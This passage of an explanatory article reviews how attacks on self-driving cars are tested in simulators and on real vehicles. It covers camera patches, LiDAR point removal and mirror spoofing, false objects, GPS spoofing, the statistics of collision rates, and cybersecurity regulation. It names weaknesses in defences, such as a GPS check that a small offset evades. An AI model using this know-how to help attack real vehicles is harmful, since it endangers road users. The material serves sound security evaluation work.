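| Test bed | What is real | Do the car's actions change its next input? | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The sensor data | No | Whether the car would brake or crash |
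| CARLA | The agent's software | Yes | Sensor physics and commercial driving software |
| Autoware with AWSIM | A driving system that also runs on vehicles | Yes | Sensor physics and the timing of the car's own computer |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer, network or sensor under test | Yes, if its commands control the simulated car | Whatever is still simulated, usually the road and traffic |

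### Where the false data enters

Researchers can add an attack to a simulation as part of the scene. For example, dos Santos and Schoop added camera attacks to a simulator as graphics effects. The software then calculates how a patch on the road shrinks with distance, tilts with the viewing angle and disappears behind other cars.

Simulation results depend on how the simulator renders light. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of their patches. They switched off lighting effects on the patch so that its colours stayed the same in any light, and they also varied its colours during design. Without those colour variations, the patch failed to stop the car. A printed patch on a real road would have to work in both sun and shade.

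Laser attacks are harder to add to a simulated scene. CARLA calculates each LiDAR point by following a straight line from the sensor to the first surface it hits. It doesn't simulate competing echoes or a firing pattern that an attacker could predict, and a mirror would look like a solid panel. Researchers therefore usually simulate LiDAR attacks by changing the sensor's raw data.

In their Autoware tests, Yoshida and colleagues removed points from the simulated LiDAR data at rates measured in real road experiments, which ties the simulated attack to a physical one. Without such measurements, a tester can easily create point clouds that no laser could produce. The method assumes that the attacker has aimed successfully. If the software determines separately for each frame whether to remove the points, the failures will be scattered evenly, whereas a real aiming error may last for several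 frames.

Testers can also introduce false data after perception, by changing the list of detected objects. Deleting a truck from that list takes little computation and can represent any cause of a missed detection, from a laser to a software fault. But because this test bypasses detection and fusion, it doesn't show whether a sensor attack could remove the truck from the list. It also can't be applied to an end-to-end policy that has no object list.

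### Eighteen thousand crossings with false objects

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, used object-level changes in 18,356 simulated runs. They call any false perception a hallucination, whatever its cause. In each run, the automated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without signals, where five other vehicles had right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed so that it would reach the junction during one.

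The team ran the scene 8,695 times without hallucinations and 9,661 times with them. Both groups, including the baseline without hallucinations, had simulated sensor error. The paper reports odds ratios, where odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. Its figures imply a baseline collision rate of about 1.3%, which we used to calculate the approximate rates in the last column.

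| Hallucination | Odds ratio | Approximate collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| A real car is missing | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| All positions are rotated | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| A car that doesn't exist appears | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Data arrives late | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (not statistically significant) | 1.9% |

The effect of late data has a threshold that the average doesn't show. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. At 54 km/h, a vehicle travels 4.4 metres in 0.29 seconds and 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds.

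The rates in the table understate the harm of a hallucination when one occurs. In half the test conditions, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the software injected a lasting hallucination. The probability ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so about four in five of these runs had no hallucination. If the runs without a hallucination crashed at the baseline rate, about one in five of the runs with one must have ended in a collision.

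The same calculation casts doubt on the other main result from Nascimento and colleagues, which is how close the car came to other vehicles. This distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs and 1.73 metres less in the runs set up for lasting hallucinations. If only 18% of those runs were affected, the distance in them would have had to shrink by an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the baseline average itself. Something besides the hallucinations must have differed between the two groups. The collision results look more reliable, because runs with a 5% hallucination setting crashed as often as the baseline runs. The team says future studies should report how many faults actually occurred.

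### A CARLA campaign against seven inputs

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) covers more kinds of attack in far fewer runs, with over 160 CARLA drives of about six minutes each. All the drives used one end-to-end agent, a version of NEAT that uses camera images and depth data. The attacks changed the data just before it reached the agent. One target was an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. The results in the table come from a summary in the study's preprint.

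| Attack | Strength | Did the agent drive with this data? | Reported result without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 80% of pixels | Yes | Weaving and some crashes |
| False depth | Five patches of 50 × 50 pixels | Yes | Wrong distances to obstacles |
| False LiDAR objects | Five clusters, 5–15 m ahead | No | Unnecessary braking |
| False event-camera signals | 60% false events | No | False motion in the data |
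| GPS spoofing | 50 m | Yes | Wrong routing decisions |
| Lost sensor messages | 50% of messages | Yes | Late or missing readings |
| Steering bias | 15° | Changes the agent's commands | Car leaves its path |

The LiDAR row can't be a valid test of the agent. According to the study, its LiDAR and event camera mainly collected research data and weren't part of the driving model, so false LiDAR points had no obvious way to make the car brake. The campaign therefore provides no evidence about conflicts between camera and LiDAR inputs in a driving agent.

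The study does record unstable control. In one drive with camera noise, the agent alternated between accelerating and braking fully before it hit a fence. However, an image with 80% of its pixels corrupted is close to a blackout and easy for a detector to recognise. The agent completed over 90% of its routes without attacks and more than 50% with them, but the study gives no collision rate for any attack.

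The study calls its GPS defence highly effective. The software rejected any position more than five metres from the planned route and replaced it with the car's true position from the simulator, which a real car would not have. The attack also shifted the reported position by ten times the five-metre threshold. A four-metre error would have been accepted and could have put the car in the wrong lane.

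The event-camera detector's results also need checking. The study reports detection above 95% for its camera detectors, but this detector's anomaly score averaged 0.61 in normal driving, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 0.76 under attack. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about a third of attacked frames.

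### Why an error in a component need not become a crash

Some errors in the junction experiments did no harm. Rotating every position 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, while the same rotation to the left had no clear effect. Hiding the third crossing car, or replacing it with a false one, made collisions rarer than in the baseline. Whether an error matters depends on where the traffic is and which gap the car was aiming for.

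Wong and colleagues show how the rest of a driving agent can cancel an error made by its neural network. They attacked three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard (NEAT, TCP and Rails) with patches designed using the internals of each agent's network. The attacker couldn't change the GPS data or the agent's other code. Patches meant to make the network stop the car worked on all three agents, and the cars failed to complete their routes.

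Patches meant to steer the car off course failed at first, even though they fooled the network. NEAT and TCP output a planned path, which a conventional controller turns into steering, but both agents ignore the path if it points too far from the next GPS point on the route. On a straight road, TCP's network planned a path to the left, towards oncoming traffic, but the car kept going straight.

When the team switched off this rule in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane despite the patch even without its rule, probably because of its controller, but it left the lane when the team inserted a fixed false direction by hand. The team calculated that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations on the map, though a test of the neural network alone would have counted these attacks as successes.

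The GPS rule checks direction, so it doesn't help when the network plans to stop. It also makes the car more dependent on GPS, which another attacker might spoof. Wong and colleagues tested only two places on one map, with agents published in 2021 and 2022 that don't use LiDAR.

Modular systems have safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that Baidu Apollo uses its neural network for predicting traffic only when an object is close and the lane markings are unclear. Apollo also smooths each object's path and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked car look as if it is about to pull out could therefore succeed against the prediction network but have no effect on Apollo.

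Seeing the same object over many frames also helps the car recover from detection errors. In the truck scene, the car has two seconds, or twenty frames, before it must brake. If an attack hides the truck in each frame with an independent probability of 90%, and a single clear detection is enough to start braking, the chance of hiding the truck in all twenty frames is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the probability per frame is 99%, that chance rises to 82%, although the two attacks can look almost equally good when measured by a detector score.

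Some errors grow instead. In a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues on nuScenes data, mislabelling a car as a motorcycle for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, so the system lost its prediction of where the car would go. Delaying the LiDAR by one second made a fusion network miss a vehicle ten metres ahead, but neither test included a car that could brake.

The difference between an attack's effect on one component and its effect on the whole vehicle is therefore hard to estimate without testing a complete system, which few studies do. Of the 59 attacks that Zhang and colleagues counted, only four were tested with even sensor fusion included. Their survey leaves out end-to-end driving, for which Wong and colleagues provide one of the few sources on how the parts around the network affect an attack.

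### How much can 250 drives show?

Crashes are rare enough in most tests that chance has a large effect on the results. In the STA experiments, the PPO policy crashed in 6.8% of 250 drives without an attack, or 17 times. If the drives are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.068 × 0.932 / 250) = 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 10%.

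The policy crashed in 6.8% of drives without an attack and in 35.6% under the STA attack, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Chance can't explain a difference that large. With random delays to one part of its input, the policy crashed in 4.0% of drives. That is 2.8 points below the rate without an attack, but the margin of error on the difference is 4 points, so random delays could do slight harm, slight good or nothing.

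Small differences between attacks take many drives to confirm. Against the SAC policy, STA caused crashes in 18.2% of drives, and altering pixels caused them in 16.8%. A study would need about 11,500 drives for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Drives are often not independent, which makes the margins wider. The 250 STA drives used only five random seeds. If results within a seed have a correlation of 0.05, the drives contain as much information as about 72 independent ones, and the margin around 6.8% grows from 3 to almost 6 points. More drives with the same seeds would do little to narrow the margin, and they would not measure how another trained attacker might perform.

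The formula above doesn't work when every run has the same result. Yoshida and colleagues saw a collision in all five runs of each set-up, but a true collision rate of 48% would produce that result in about one in 40 sets of five runs. Similarly, if a defence prevents every crash in n independent drives, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 250 drives that is 1.2%, close to the baseline rate in the junction study.

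### What a sound test would include

A fair test compares the attack with runs of the same car in the same scenes, some with no attack or fault and some with ordinary faults such as a frozen LiDAR, a dirty lens or randomly late messages. If the car crashes as often with a randomly late LiDAR as with a carefully timed replay, the attacker's timing adds nothing and the car has a more basic problem with delayed data.

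Researchers should state what the attacker can access and know. An attacker who can rewrite camera images inside the driving computer shouldn't be ranked with one who has a lamp at the roadside, unless the table makes the difference clear. Attacks also need matching budgets, and changing the same number of frames isn't always enough, because thirty replayed images differ from the true ones by far more than thirty images with invisible noise. In that case, it makes more sense to compare attackers with the same access and the same amount of training.

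When a test includes a defence, the attacker should know about it and adapt to it. The four-metre GPS error shows how little an attacker needs to adapt to defeat some defences. Because a weak attacker can make any defence look strong, researchers should train several attackers from different starting points and report the results for the most damaging one as well as the average. They should then test the most damaging attacker again on new drives, since picking the best of several results exaggerates how well that attacker works.

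Simulations need to cover several maps and weather conditions to show that a result holds beyond one junction and one set of conditions. Nascimento and colleagues chose a junction partly because of US crash reports for automated and driver-assistance vehicles from 2021 to 2025. After the team removed vehicles that were parked, stopped or reversing, junctions accounted for 34.8% of the reports that alleged injuries. These reports help researchers choose scenes, but they don't measure risk per kilometre.

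Collisions should be only one of the measurements:

- **Control:** the signs of unstable driving described earlier, such as steering reversals, counted in every drive up to the moment of any crash.
- **Detection delay:** the time from the first false reading to the alarm, and the share of alarms that come early enough to prevent a collision. In the truck scene, an alarm after 2.5 seconds is correct but too late for a full stop.
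- **False alarms:** alarms per hour of normal driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a single alarm.
- **Lost journeys:** how often the defence stops or slows a car that was not under attack.

Short scenes make this much testing manageable. Five test conditions (no attack, ordinary faults, random attacks, a learned attack and an attacker who knows the defence) on four maps in three kinds of weather make 60 combinations. At 250 drives each, that is 15,000 drives. If each drive lasts five seconds, the total is about 21 hours of simulated driving, compared with about 16 hours for the 160 long drives in the CARLA campaign. Each condition would have 3,000 drives, so if the drives are independent, the margin of error around a 6.8% collision rate falls to 0.9 percentage points. Training the attackers would take longer.

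### From the simulator to a real car

Running more simulations makes the results more precise but not more realistic. The CARLA campaign synchronised every sensor with the simulator's clock. In a real car, clocks drift and messages arrive irregularly, so a replay detector tested with perfect timing could raise many more false alarms on the road. Simulated camera and LiDAR data can also lack the effects of glare, dirt and stray echoes, which make ordinary data look suspicious.

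A simulator may exaggerate an attack by letting it work perfectly in every frame, or miss one because it doesn't model the physics involved. Simulators can miss mirror attacks for this second reason, so *Seeing is Deceiving* includes a test with a Kia Soul EV that carried a 128-channel LiDAR and ran Autoware.AI, an older version of Autoware. Outdoors, the team used mirrors to add false objects and to hide real ones. They ran some tests with the car's own software in full control, and report that the mirrors caused detection errors and unsafe planning and control.

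Tests like this are scarce. In Sato and colleagues' road tests, a person drove whenever the car went faster than 15 km/h. The physical evidence and the simulated evidence therefore come from different experiments. Yoshida and colleagues combined the two, which requires assuming that removal rates measured on one road also hold on another.

A direct check would be to run the same attack in simulation and on a real car. If both cars stop detecting a dummy at the same distance and brake at the same moment, there is some reason to trust the simulator for that attack. Low-speed runs at a closed site would be enough to begin with. Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which use the car's real computer, could then cover higher speeds. The CARLA campaign's team has bought a 1:18-scale car with a camera and a LiDAR for what they call hardware-in-the-loop tests, but its braking and sensors are very different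 from a full-size car's.

Simulation results are best read as showing what a particular agent does if false sensor data reaches it. Outside researchers don't know how a commercial robotaxi's agent would react to such data or how likely the data is to reach it.

### What regulators ask of manufacturers

Manufacturers can test their own systems, and UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity requires them to in the many countries that apply it, including Japan and those in the European Union. To get a new vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to that vehicle type, and test its protective measures. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor them for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year.

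Manufacturers often use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these duties. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes of attack, and rate each route by its potential harm and feasibility. They then decide how to treat the risk and check that the treatment works. Physical experiments help them rate feasibility, and closed-loop simulations help them rate harm. Neither document prescribes a LiDAR-spoofing test or sets a maximum collision rate under attack, so two manufacturers can comply after running very different tests.
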